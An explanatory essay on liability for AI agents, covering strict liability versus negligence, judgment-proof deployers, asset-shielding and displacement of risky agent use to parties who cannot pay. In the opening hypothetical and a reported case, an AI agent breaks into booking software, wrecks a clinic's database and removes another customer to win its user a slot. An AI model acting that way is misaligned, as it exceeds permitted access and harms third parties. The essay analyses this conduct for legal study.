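# Liability for AI agents and the shift of risky deployment to actors who cannot pay

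## The question and the legal terms it uses

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. AI agents are AI systems that take actions such as sending email, spending money or running code with little human direction. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) asks whether the people who develop and deploy these systems should be liable for outcomes they could not fully anticipate. One proposal is to make AI companies pay for any harm their agents cause. A common objection is that liability deters only people with assets to lose, so the riskiest uses of agents might shift to people who cannot pay.

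In a hypothetical case, a patient tells an AI agent to get an appointment at a fully booked dental clinic. The agent finds a flaw in the clinic's booking software, breaks in, and wrecks the appointment database while making room. The clinic loses $200,000 in repairs and cancelled work. Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a user in Australia wanted to join a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer off the list.

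Suppose a large AI company ran the clinic agent as a service. A court orders the company to pay $200,000, and it pays. Now suppose a hobbyist with $5,000 in savings ran the same agent on a home computer, and it did the same damage. The court can make the same order, but the clinic will collect at most $5,000 and bear the other $195,000 itself. It may well collect nothing, because lawyers typically turn down even good claims against uninsured individuals who could pay only a fraction of the damages, as *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles, 2006) found.

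### What liability is for, and the two main rules

Liability serves two purposes, deterrence and compensation. It deters because the prospect of paying gives people a reason to avoid causing harm. On compensation, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, describes the liability system as an implicit insurer of accident victims.

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Shavell writes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Commentators disagree about whether advanced AI should count as one of these activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat the development of frontier systems like blasting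 with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for the large general-purpose models that underlie today's agents, partly because negligence better accounts for the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

The rules also differ in what a court must establish. Strict liability requires proof of the harm and its cause, while negligence also requires a judgment about which precautions were worth taking and whether the defendant took them. That judgment is difficult when, as Axios notes, norms of reasonable practice are still emerging.

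People can respond to liability by changing their care or their activity level. Care means the precautions someone takes each time they do an activity. For a driver, it includes how fast they drive, and for someone running an agent, it might include having a person approve each change before the agent makes it. Activity level means how much of the activity someone does, regardless of how carefully they do it, such as how many miles they drive or how many tasks they give the agent.

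Some made-up figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose the approval step costs $1 per task and cuts the chance of a $200,000 accident from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000. Expected harm, the chance multiplied by the loss, falls from $10 per task to $2. The step costs less than the harm it prevents, so assume a court would require it. Each careful task then costs society $1 in care and $2 in expected harm, or $3 in total.

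A strictly liable company bears the full $3 cost of each task and drops every task worth less than that. A company liable only for negligence takes the approval step and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so it bears only the $1 cost of that step. It therefore keeps running tasks worth $2 that cost society $3. In Shavell's notation, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *z* the number of tasks. The company bears *z(x + p(x)h)* under strict liability and only *zx* under negligence.

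In this simple model, both rules produce the same care if the company can pay. Only strict liability also limits the number of tasks to those worth their full cost. So when a company cuts back its agents under strict liability, the rule may be working as intended. This becomes a problem if someone else takes on the tasks the company drops.

### The parties behind an agent's action

An agent cannot owe money, so a court has to look for a person or company behind it. There are usually several.

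The developer is the organisation that trains the AI model. A language model on its own produces only text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools and accounts. The harness passes the user's request to the model, receives a recommended step, carries out that step through a tool such as a web browser, checks the result and repeats the process. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces causal responsibility through this loop and attributes both accepting the model's recommendation and using the tools to the harness. This engineering account of causation does not settle whether the harness's author or the person running it should pay.

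A hosting company may supply the computers. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work, and the user is the person who gives it a task. One party can fill several of these roles, as in the clinic case if the model is open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's involvement.

| Role | When the large company runs the agent | When the hobbyist runs the agent |
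|---|---|---|
| Developer | The large company | The same company, which published the model |
| Harness author | The large company | Volunteers who give the code away |
| Hosting company | The large company or a cloud provider | None; the agent runs on a home computer |
| Deployer | The large company | The hobbyist |
| User | The patient, as a customer | The hobbyist, who is also the patient |

If the clinic can sue only the deployer, the most it can recover is the hobbyist's $5,000. If it can also sue the developer, the large company is again a possible defendant, even though it neither ran the agent nor knew of the task. Much of the argument over AI liability is about whether that is fair and how developers would respond.

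Commercial agents also often combine parts made by different parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Most of those not made by frontier companies or Chinese developers relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Seven of the 30 had open-source harnesses or frameworks. The software company HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that businesses use to build agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party bears clear responsibility in such chains. Their sample favours large, established products, so it is a poor guide to small projects, though they mention OpenClaw, an open-source agent that drew wide attention in early 2026.

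*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the operators of outside tools and the human reviewer to the list of parties who share the work, and finds no legal regime that apportions responsibility among all of them.

### Four ways to be judgment-proof

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award, or if it is out of the court's reach. A hobbyist is the obvious example, but there are other ways to be judgment-proof.

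**Having few assets** is a matter of degree. In Gilles's illustration, a person with $20,000 can pay a $10,000 claim in full, but is 80% judgment-proof against a $100,000 claim and 98% against a $1 million claim. By that measure, the hobbyist is 97.5% judgment-proof against the clinic's claim. The incentive to avoid harm shrinks along with the payment. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that this happens because people treat a liability larger than their assets as if it were equal to their assets.

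Businesses can be in the same position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) identifies a "classic judgment-proof problem" among the young, often underfunded companies that sell AI-produced legal services. Noema points out that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt even the company that made it.

Very small harms escape liability for a different reason. Gilles estimates that claims below about $5,000 are seldom worth a lawyer's time, however wealthy the defendant is. The person who lost a place in the fitness class would probably not sue a rich company either.

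**Being impossible to identify.** A victim cannot sue someone nobody can identify, and agents often leave little evidence of who is using them. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. A clinic with only its server logs might never learn that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was.

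Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, use "judgment proof" only for people who cannot pay, and treat untraceable people separately because their incentives differ. Limited assets cap what a person can pay, but the hobbyist still faces the full cost of any harm up to $5,000. Anonymity reduces the expected payment by a percentage. If victims trace one deployer in ten, a deployer, rich or poor, can expect to pay a tenth of the harm, whether that harm is $500 or $5 million.

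**Being beyond the court's reach abroad.** A judgment initially has force only within the territory of the court that gave it. LoPucki explains in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that a foreign country may require the parties to argue the whole case again before its courts will help to collect. Where the deployer's property is therefore matters more than where the deployer is. A victim can collect from a foreign deployer with enough money in a bank account in the victim's country, but may be unable to collect from a local deployer who has moved everything overseas.

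LoPucki describes several ways to **arrange one's assets to avoid paying**, besides moving wealth abroad. A business can pledge its property to a lender, who then gets paid before any accident victim, or put the property in another company's name. Individuals can put money into assets that creditors may not seize, such as pensions and, up to a limit in many places, a home.

LoPucki imagines the oil company Exxon selling everything it owns to separate entities, giving the proceeds to its shareholders and paying to keep using the same equipment. Its operations do not change, but there is nothing left for a victim to collect. An AI business could do this with much less effort by setting up a shell company with $100 in the bank to rent computing power and run the agent, while a sister company holds the money.

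LoPucki expected such structures to spread until liability ended. But he acknowledged that few large corporations had fully adopted them, which he attributed to cost, public relations and social norms. Those factors presumably restrain a new company less.

The route matters because remedies that work against one may fail against another. A financial responsibility requirement allows only those with a set amount of assets or insurance to carry out an activity. It targets people with few assets, and it has to be compulsory because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes, judgment-proof actors have no interest in insuring against liabilities they will never pay. It does little about a deployer nobody can find. Residual liability requires another party to pay whatever damages the party first liable cannot. In the clinic case, it could make the developer pay the unpaid $195,000.

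### The claim, link by link

The claim that strict liability would push risky agents towards people who cannot pay rests on three links:

1. Liability makes solvent companies withdraw their agents or restrict what those agents can do.
2. Others then supply the same capability.
3. Those others take less care than the companies did.

Any of them could be false even if the others are true. A company might keep its agent on sale, add an approval step and charge more. Or it might withdraw the agent, and users might find the alternatives too weak or too much trouble. Hobbyists might also be careful regardless of lawsuits, because an agent that can wreck a clinic's database can wreck their own files.

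Displacement is the movement of a risky activity from parties who would pay for harm to parties who would not. It can easily be confused with a simple fall in deployment, or with risky use that would have happened anyway. We can extend the invented figures to separate these cases. Suppose that under a negligence rule the large company runs 1,000,000 careful tasks a year, and hobbyists run 50,000 without the approval step. Lawmakers then switch to strict liability, and the company drops 300,000 tasks.

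If hobbyists still run 50,000 tasks after the change, deployment has fallen but no tasks have moved to them. Displacement is only the increase that the new rule causes, and hobbyists were already running those 50,000 tasks. If the rule causes their total to rise to 150,000, then 100,000 tasks have moved and 200,000 have disappeared.

In that last scenario, expected harm rises from $2.5 million to $2.9 million a year, even though people run fewer tasks overall. A careless task in this example carries five times the expected harm of a careful one, so the total rises if more than a fifth of the tasks the company drops move to the newcomers. If the newcomers were as careful as the company, displacement could not raise the total.

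A change in the liability rule can improve compensation while weakening deterrence. The careful company owed its victims nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it pays for the $1.4 million of harm expected from its remaining 700,000 tasks. Ignoring the little that hobbyists could pay, the harm that victims must bear themselves falls from $2.5 million to $1.5 million, even though total harm rises in the same year. People who care mainly about preventing accidents and people who care mainly about compensating victims could therefore reach opposite conclusions about strict liability.

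Real data will rarely be this clear. If the number of hobbyist agents grew after a liability law passed, that would be weak evidence of displacement, because the number might have grown anyway as models became cheaper and easier to run. To show displacement, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the law, for example by looking at a similar place that did not change its rules.

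## How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

The last step in the displacement claim is that whoever takes over risky agents will be less careful than the companies that gave them up. The standard argument for this comes from Shavell's 1986 article on the judgment-proof problem.

### The model

As in the earlier formulas, *x* is the cost of care and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. The loss from an accident is now written *L*. Each extra dollar of care reduces the probability of an accident by less than the one before. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Beyond that level, another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

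Under strict liability, a person who owns at least *L*, the harm an accident would cause, would pay for all of it and so chooses the efficient level of care. A person whose assets, *y*, are less than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y*, where *x* is spending on care and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident. They take less care because preventing an accident saves them less than it saves the victim. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who might cause $1,000,000 of harm. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to that person, although it spares victims an expected $1,000.

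In the 1986 model, people take more care as their assets rise, until they can pay in full, and people with few enough assets take no care. Care in the model is non-monetary, meaning effort or attention that does not use up money a victim could later collect.

### A worked example

Suppose a deployer is considering running an agent that could cause a $1,000,000 loss. The figures below are invented. The cost of the safeguards is the value of the deployer's own time, and the deployer is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average cost. The last three columns show the deployer's expected cost under strict liability at different levels of assets.

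| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Deployer with $100,000 | Deployer with $300,000 | Deployer with $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Basic | $5,000 | 2% | $25,000 | $7,000 | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Strong | $14,000 | 0.5% | $19,000 | $14,500 | $15,500 | $17,500 |

Strong safeguards have the lowest total cost to society, but the cheapest choice for the deployer with $100,000 is to use none, and for the deployer with $300,000 it is to use basic ones. Deployers switch from none to basic at about $167,000 of assets. Strong safeguards cost $9,000 more than basic ones and cut the chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, so they pay for themselves only if the deployer has at least $600,000 to lose.

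The deployer also has to decide whether to run the agent at all. Suppose running it would bring in $10,000. The deployer with $100,000 in assets would go ahead, because it expects to lose only $5,000 to lawsuits. But the expected harm is $50,000, so society is $40,000 worse off. Even with strong safeguards, the agent costs society $19,000, so nobody should run it for $10,000. Yet every deployer with less than $250,000 would. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

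Shavell points out in the article on asset requirements that those with the fewest assets tend to take the least care and also to have the weakest reason to stay out of the activity.

### Negligence compared with strict liability

Now suppose the rule is negligence and the law requires strong safeguards. A deployer who uses them spends $14,000 and owes nothing if an accident happens. With basic safeguards, the deployer spends $5,000 and runs a 2% risk of losing everything. The expected costs are equal for a deployer with $450,000 in assets, so the asset level above which deployers choose strong safeguards falls from $600,000 to $450,000.

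Shavell argues that when assets are limited, negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. An actor who meets the negligence standard pays nothing, while better safeguards under strict liability only make a payment less likely.

Switching from negligence to strict liability would reduce care among deployers with assets between $450,000 and $600,000. A deployer with $500,000, for example, would drop from strong safeguards to basic ones, raising the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 2%. Its own cost would rise from $14,000 to $15,000, so the switch would deter it only from deploying agents that it values at between $14,000 and $15,000.

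In this example, the choice of rule makes no difference for actors with less than $450,000 in assets. A hobbyist with $5,000 uses no safeguards under either rule. So if strict liability increases the danger from hobbyists' agents, it is probably because hobbyists run more of them, since the rule gives each hobbyist no new reason to be careless.

Negligence has this advantage only if courts can judge care fairly accurately. If courts wrongly found half of the deployers with strong safeguards negligent, those safeguards would offer less protection from lawsuits, and deployers would need about $514,000 in assets before choosing them.

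The advantage of negligence over strict liability also depends on which accidents a negligent deployer has to pay for. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, 2% of deployers with basic safeguards have an accident, but 0.5% would have had one even with strong safeguards. If courts excuse that quarter of the accidents, a deployer with basic safeguards has only a 1.5% chance of having to pay. Deployers then take strong care only if they have at least $600,000 in assets, the same threshold as under strict liability.

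Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this result holds generally when care is non-monetary and affects only the probability of an accident. Shavell's survey of accident law uses the simpler version of negligence, on the grounds that courts often lack the information to work out what would have happened with proper care. Detailed logs of an agent's actions might provide some of that information, and this could help careless deployers as well as their victims.

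A lower legal standard might lead people with few assets to take more care. A deployer with $120,000 ignores a rule requiring strong safeguards, because complying costs $14,000 and using none costs an expected $6,000 in liability. If the law required only basic safeguards, the same deployer could avoid liability for $5,000 and would do so. Expected harm would fall from $50,000 to $20,000.

Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, prove a general version of this. The best standard for a given person is the efficient level of care or the highest level that their assets will induce them to meet, whichever is lower. But a single low standard would let rich companies take less care too, and it would do little about the poorest deployers. The hobbyist with $5,000 expects to lose only $250 by using no safeguards, so they would ignore any standard that cost more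 than $250 to meet.

### Why people with few assets decline insurance

Liability insurance could in principle restore the missing incentive, because an insurer that has to cover the whole loss will charge for the whole risk. But that price also discourages people with few assets from buying it. In Shavell's example, if someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

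Insurance is a worse deal for the deployer with $100,000. Without safeguards, a fair premium for full cover is $50,000, ten times what the deployer expects to lose without insurance. Even if the insurer can check the safeguards and cuts the premium to $5,000 for a deployer who uses strong ones, insurance and safeguards together cost $19,000, compared with an expected loss of $5,000 with neither.

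Shavell finds that a risk-neutral person who cannot cover the loss never buys insurance voluntarily. Risk-averse people, who will pay extra to avoid a large loss, do buy it under strict liability if their assets exceed a critical level. That level is higher when insurers cannot observe how much care people take. Under negligence, nobody in the basic model buys insurance, because anyone willing to pay the premium would do better to meet the standard of care and owe nothing.

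A cap on damages can have the same effect as a lack of assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan analyse legal caps on liability as a form of the judgment-proof problem. Companies can also write caps into their contracts, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* reports that many providers of AI legal services limit their liability in their terms of service. Such terms could weaken a rich company's incentive to protect its customers, but they would not normally bind an outsider such as the dental clinic.

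### When safeguards cost money

Many safeguards, such as monitoring services and outside testing, cost money, and a victim can't collect money that the deployer has already spent. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that people who might go bankrupt can therefore take too much care as well as too little.

This happens because bankruptcy subsidises spending on care. If an accident takes everything a deployer has left, they would have lost the money they spent on safeguards anyway. The deployer now minimises *x + p(x)(y − x)*, and each dollar of care effectively costs them only *1 − p(x)* dollars. If this discount is large enough, it outweighs the effect of the deployer having less to lose than the victim.

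Miceli and Segerson (2002) show in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that, under strict liability, the poorest people spend too little on care. Spending rises with assets and can exceed the efficient level among people who can almost pay damages in full. It falls back to the efficient level for people with enough assets to stay solvent after an accident.

The discount is small when accidents are rare. In the worked example, it cuts the effective cost of basic safeguards from $5,000 to $4,900 and the cost of strong safeguards from $14,000 to $13,930. Deployers switch to basic safeguards at about $163,000 in assets instead of $167,000, and to strong ones at $602,000 instead of $600,000. Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, likewise conclude that firms take excess care only under quite specific assumptions, and that the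 effect is likely to be small even then. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that the discount applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

Which liability rule induces more care can also depend on whether care costs money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that people who cannot pay in full take more care under negligence if care is non-monetary and they are risk-averse, but more under strict liability if care costs money. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) points out that MacMinn uses the version of negligence in which careless people pay only for accidents that their carelessness caused. They are therefore less likely to have to pay than under strict liability, so bankruptcy subsidises their care less.

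In the worked example, this reversal is tiny. With monetary care, strong safeguards begin at assets of $605,000 under MacMinn's version of negligence, compared with $602,000 under strict liability. Under the simpler version of negligence, the threshold rises only from $450,000 to $455,000. For rare accidents, whether courts excuse accidents that would have happened anyway matters much more than whether the safeguards cost money.

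### Care that limits the damage

Some precautions, such as backups, reduce the harm an accident causes without making it less likely. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of destroying data worth $1,000,000, and that spending $6,000 worth of the deployer's time on backups would reduce the loss to $100,000. The backups are worthwhile because they prevent $18,000 of expected harm.

A strictly liable deployer with $250,000 in assets will not make backups. Without backups, it has a 2% chance of losing all $250,000, an expected loss of $5,000. With backups, its expected cost is $8,000, which consists of $6,000 for the backups and $2,000 for a 2% chance of paying $100,000. The deployer could pay for the smaller accident in full, but risking bankruptcy in the larger one costs it less.

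Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that people in this position take either efficient care or none. A deployer with $250,000 would gain nothing by reducing the loss from $1,000,000 to $500,000, because it would lose all its assets in either case. With the figures above, deployers make backups if they have at least $400,000 under strict liability, or at least $300,000 under negligence. The threshold here is lower under negligence even if courts excuse harm that proper care would not have prevented.

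### Defendants whom victims cannot find or do not sue

Anonymity and limited assets have the same effect on care when care affects only the probability of an accident and costs no money, even though anonymity scales liability down and limited assets cap it. A rich company that victims can trace one time in ten behaves like a traceable person whose assets equal a tenth of the loss. In the main example, such a company uses no safeguards. The two effects multiply, so a person with $600,000 whom victims can trace half the time behaves like a traceable person with $300,000.

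Limited assets and a low chance of being traced have different effects when care limits the damage. Suppose an accident has a 2% chance of happening, and a precaution would cut the loss from $1,000,000 to $500,000. A solvent company that victims trace one time in four would save an expected $2,500 in liability, so it has some reason to take the precaution. A traceable deployer with only $250,000 has no such reason, because it would lose all $250,000 with or without the precaution.

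Higher damages can correct for the fact that some injurers are never identified. Shavell's survey explains that if a court reaches only half of those responsible, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. This works only if the defendants it reaches can pay the larger sum, so higher damages cannot correct for a lack of assets.

Even when victims know who harmed them, they may decide that a lawsuit is not worth the expense. In Miceli and Segerson's model, the defendant's legal costs come out of their assets first, and the victim sues only if what remains would exceed the victim's own costs. If each side would spend $40,000, nobody sues a defendant with less than $80,000, so such a person takes no care. Someone slightly richer may spend money on care partly to reduce their remaining assets enough that a lawsuit is not worth bringing.

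### Other reasons to be careful

Shavell's model leaves out several motives that could make people with few assets more careful, including the fear of losing everything. The model does allow for risk aversion, and Friehe shows that under strict liability this can lead some people who cannot quite pay for a loss to take more care than richer people who can, because a given loss can matter less to someone who would remain wealthy after paying it. In Friehe's numerical example, with a loss of 10 units, people with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than people with 15.6 or more. But care still falls as assets shrink below the size of the loss, so this result is no reason to expect more care from someone who could pay only 1% of it.

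Businesses may also have future profits to protect. A start-up might have $100,000 in the bank and expected future profits worth $600,000 to its owners. If an accident would close the business, the owners have $700,000 at stake, enough to make strong safeguards worthwhile in the worked example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners trying to keep their company alive can take more care than is efficient when liability is the main threat to its survival.

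When poor profits are the main threat to a firm's survival, the same model predicts even less care than Shavell's does. A start-up running out of money may not last long enough to face a lawsuit, and spending on safeguards makes it more likely to fail. For many young AI companies, whether the effect is to increase or reduce care probably depends on how close they are to running out of cash.

Reputation works best when the people at risk are the company's customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. It protects outsiders less. The clinic was not a customer of the company that ran the agent, and the patient who wanted an appointment might have been satisfied with the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites research suggesting that reputation becomes less effective as competition increases.

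Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, although Shavell notes that imposing them is costly for society. These penalties do little to deter deployers whom nobody can identify.

These motives probably vary a good deal among people and companies with the same assets. A start-up that hopes to grow has future profits and a reputation to protect, while the owners of a shell company can close it after an accident and open another.

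## How liability can change who carries out a risky activity

Carelessness among people with few assets matters more if liability also shifts more of the risky work to them. This can happen because liability costs less for a party that cannot pay damages than for one that can.

### The cost advantage of being unable to pay

In the clinic example, a careful task costs the large company $1 under negligence and $3 under strict liability. A small service with $5,000 in assets skips the approval step and causes an accident once in 20,000 tasks. Each accident costs it only $5,000, so its expected loss is 25 cents per task under either rule.

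Suppose the small service is also less efficient and spends $2 more per task than the large company on computing and support. Under negligence, its total cost of $2.25 is too high to compete with the large company's $1. Under strict liability, the large company must also pay for the harm it causes, which raises its cost to $3, so the small service can undercut it without becoming more efficient.

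This price advantage matters most when buyers cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that when deployers bear little of the harm they cause, cheap unaudited agents crowd out careful ones. It predicts the opposite when deployers do have to pay, because the capital to absorb a failure then becomes a competitive advantage. Strict liability could produce both effects in the same market, since it burdens suppliers who can pay damages but has little effect on those who cannot.

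Companies might also leave only part of a market. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that holds agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose agents working in it. The drawback is that OpenAI or Google might then decline to build specialised agents. Small specialists could fill the gap, and many AI providers in legal services are already young companies with little money.

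### Which firms survive

*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) models how an industry responds to liability when its competing firms are uninsured and strictly liable for accidents, but can lose no more than they are worth. If large firms have no advantage in production or in preventing accidents, only the smallest firms survive.

In the model, the cost per unit of output is *r + s(q) + qℓ(k)*. Here *r* is the return investors require, *q* is the accident rate per unit, *s(q)* is the safety spending needed to achieve that rate, and *ℓ(k)* is what a firm of size *k* expects to lose in an accident. This expected loss grows with the firm's size until the firm can pay for the worst possible accident, so smaller firms have lower costs.

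One hypothetical company runs 1,000 tasks a year and has $100,000 in assets. Another runs 100,000 tasks and has $10 million, so each has $100 in assets per task. Each task has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 million accident. The large company expects to pay $10 per task in damages, but the small one expects to pay only $1 because it can't pay more than its $100,000 in assets.

But large companies may be better at preventing accidents. They can correct a flaw in an agent for every customer at once, which makes the correction cheap per task. If both companies in this example spend the same per task on safety, the large company has the lower liability cost when its accident rate is less than a tenth of the small company's.

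Van ’t Veld and colleagues found a stricter condition under which liability is certain to raise welfare, measured as consumer benefit plus profits, minus the harm that firms do not pay for. For the same safety spending per unit, the accident rate (*q*) must fall at least in proportion to firm size (*k*), so a firm twice as large must have no more than half the accident rate. In symbols, the condition is *(∂q/∂k)(k/q) ≤ −1*.

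When the paper's "no regret" condition holds, a company 100 times as large as a small one has no more accidents in total, and it spreads the cost of each over 100 times as many tasks. Liability then favours large firms however big the accidents are. Welfare rises as long as the shift towards large firms does not make the industry less competitive.

Liability can still do good if the condition fails, but the outcome may depend on how large accidents are. Suppose the large company's accident rate is a twentieth of the small company's. With $1 million accidents, the large company expects to pay 50 cents per task and the small company $1, so the large company has the advantage. If accidents grow to $5 million, the large company's expected payment rises to $2.50, while the small company's stays at $1 because it cannot pay any more per accident. The advantage then shifts to the small company, even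 though it cannot cover the damage.

Van ’t Veld and colleagues looked for evidence on the condition in US workplace injury figures, an imperfect guide to accidents that harm outsiders. In construction in 1994, sites with 50 to 249 workers had 14.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4.3 at sites with 1,000 or more. But the smallest sites, with up to ten workers, had only 7.6. The widest gap they report comes from older data on the primary metals industry, where plants with 50 to 99 workers had almost 20 times the injury rate of plants with 2,500 or more. That is still below the ratio of at least 25 that the condition requires. They considered the evidence inconclusive, partly because the figures did not show what each firm spent on safety.

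The condition is much harder to meet when the small party is an individual. To meet it, a company that runs 1,000,000 tasks a year would need an accident rate one-thousandth that of a hobbyist who runs 1,000. In the clinic example, the approval step reduces the rate only to a fifth. So the guarantee probably does not cover a shift from large AI services to individuals. The effect of liability in that case depends on how much work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes.

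### Separating the risky work from the assets

The entry of newcomers is only one way risky activity can move. Van 't Veld and colleagues offer their model as one explanation for the growth in small firms that Ringleb and Wiggins reported in hazardous US industries. Ringleb and Wiggins themselves suggested that large firms were shedding their most dangerous work.

A company can limit what it pays for harm from a risky activity by moving the work into a subsidiary with few assets. Shareholders, including parent companies, can normally lose only what they have invested. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, use a taxi business to explain how this affects the size of firms. If an owner adds a cab to a company, victims of accidents involving its other cabs can claim the new cab's value too, so the owner has a reason to keep each company small.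 But because owners do not pay for all the harm, the industry puts too many cabs on the road.

Che and Spier's 2005 draft of *Strategic Judgment Proofing* describes how New York taxi owners split large fleets into companies with two or three cabs each. A man left permanently disabled by a taxi accident won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000.

A company can also avoid owning much. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, cite earlier work suggesting that liability leads firms to replace equipment with labour, which a court cannot seize. The shell company in the first section, which rents its computing power, would have a similar advantage.

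A large company can stop doing the risky work itself and buy the result from a supplier with few assets. According to a National Science Foundation summary of a research grant, such suppliers, and subsidiaries with few assets, expect to go bankrupt if an accident happens and gamble on earning enough before then to make the business worthwhile. In 1990, when a new US law was about to remove the effective limits on liability for oil spills, a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea. The price for taking on the risk was at least ten cents a barrel, according to van ’t Veld and colleagues.

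Such a supplier is better off paying its profits to its owners as it earns them, because victims could claim any money it kept. Van ’t Veld and colleagues use this point to challenge Beard's finding that firms close to bankruptcy may spend too much on care. That finding depends on the firm keeping spare cash that it would lose in an accident. If the owners can withdraw the cash first, they bear the full cost of safeguards.

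Owners can go further and close the company before anyone sues. Mason and Swanson show that this can be the most profitable choice when the harm is large and takes a long time to appear. US states commonly allow claims against former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, according to Hansmann and Kraakman, but some harms stay hidden for longer. Most accidents like the one at the clinic would come to light within days, but a security flaw that an agent leaves in a client's software might not.

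### Borrowing so that victims find nothing

A company can also leave victims with nothing to collect while still doing the risky work itself. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, study an entrepreneur who needs outside money for a business that may harm bystanders. The entrepreneur can raise it through secured debt, which puts the lender's claim ahead of those of accident victims.

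The 2005 draft illustrates this with an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 from the business. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Taking care cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% but takes effort worth $18 to the entrepreneur. If the whole loan is secured, the lender would take the licence after an accident and the victim would get the $200. Taking care is therefore worthwhile for the entrepreneur, because it saves an expected $20 for $18 of effort.

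But the entrepreneur can borrow $500 instead, pledging the future earnings as well as the licence, and spend or hide the extra $200. The lender doesn't raise the interest rate, because the pledged assets cover the whole loan. After an accident, nothing would be left for the victim. The entrepreneur has already taken the money out, so taking care to prevent an accident no longer saves them anything.

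Che and Spier show that even a company with enough assets to pay for any accident may borrow until it can no longer pay. How much it borrows depends on how easily its owners can use the extra cash where victims cannot reach it. If they can do so with little waste, they borrow against all the company's assets and take no care to prevent accidents. Secured borrowing can also make a project profitable for the owners even when its harm outweighs its benefits.

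In the taxi example, paying victims before lenders stops the entrepreneur from borrowing too much. But the lender now risks losing the loan, so it raises the amount due from $300 to about $333, which leaves the entrepreneur only $167 to lose. Care then saves the entrepreneur an expected $16.70 but costs $18, so the entrepreneur doesn't take it. Che and Spier find that a mixed rule works better in their model. Lenders keep first claim up to the amount the business needs, and victims are paid before any further debt.

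How a risky activity ends up with an actor who cannot pay affects how dangerous it becomes. A subsidiary may keep the parent company's engineers and safeguards, at least at first, while a new entrant may never have had them. When a firm takes on secured debt, the same people keep running the same agents but have less reason to be careful.

### What keeps the work with companies that can pay

Passing risky work to a supplier with no assets can cost a company more in liability than it saves, because such a supplier takes too little care and causes more accidents. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) makes this argument and applies it to the oil industry, where companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The argument is presumably strongest where a court can still hold the hiring company responsible for some of the harm.

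Customers may insist on a well-funded supplier if they expect to be among its victims, or if a court could make them pay what the supplier cannot. *The "Polluter Pays Principle"* (Boyd and Ingberman, 1996) analyses the second case. When only the supplier is liable, its customers have no reason to care whether it is solvent. When customers share the liability, wealthy ones prefer suppliers with more capital, partly because such suppliers have more reason to be careful, while customers with little to lose prefer cheaper suppliers with less capital. Both groups may still use the same supplier if economies of scale in production are large.

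A hospital that could be sued over its agents might therefore stay with a large AI company even at a higher price. The patient in the clinic example probably would not, because the harm fell on someone else and the patient had little to lose. Even customers who are at risk themselves do not always insist on being able to sue. For example, many people use AI legal services whose terms limit how much they could recover.

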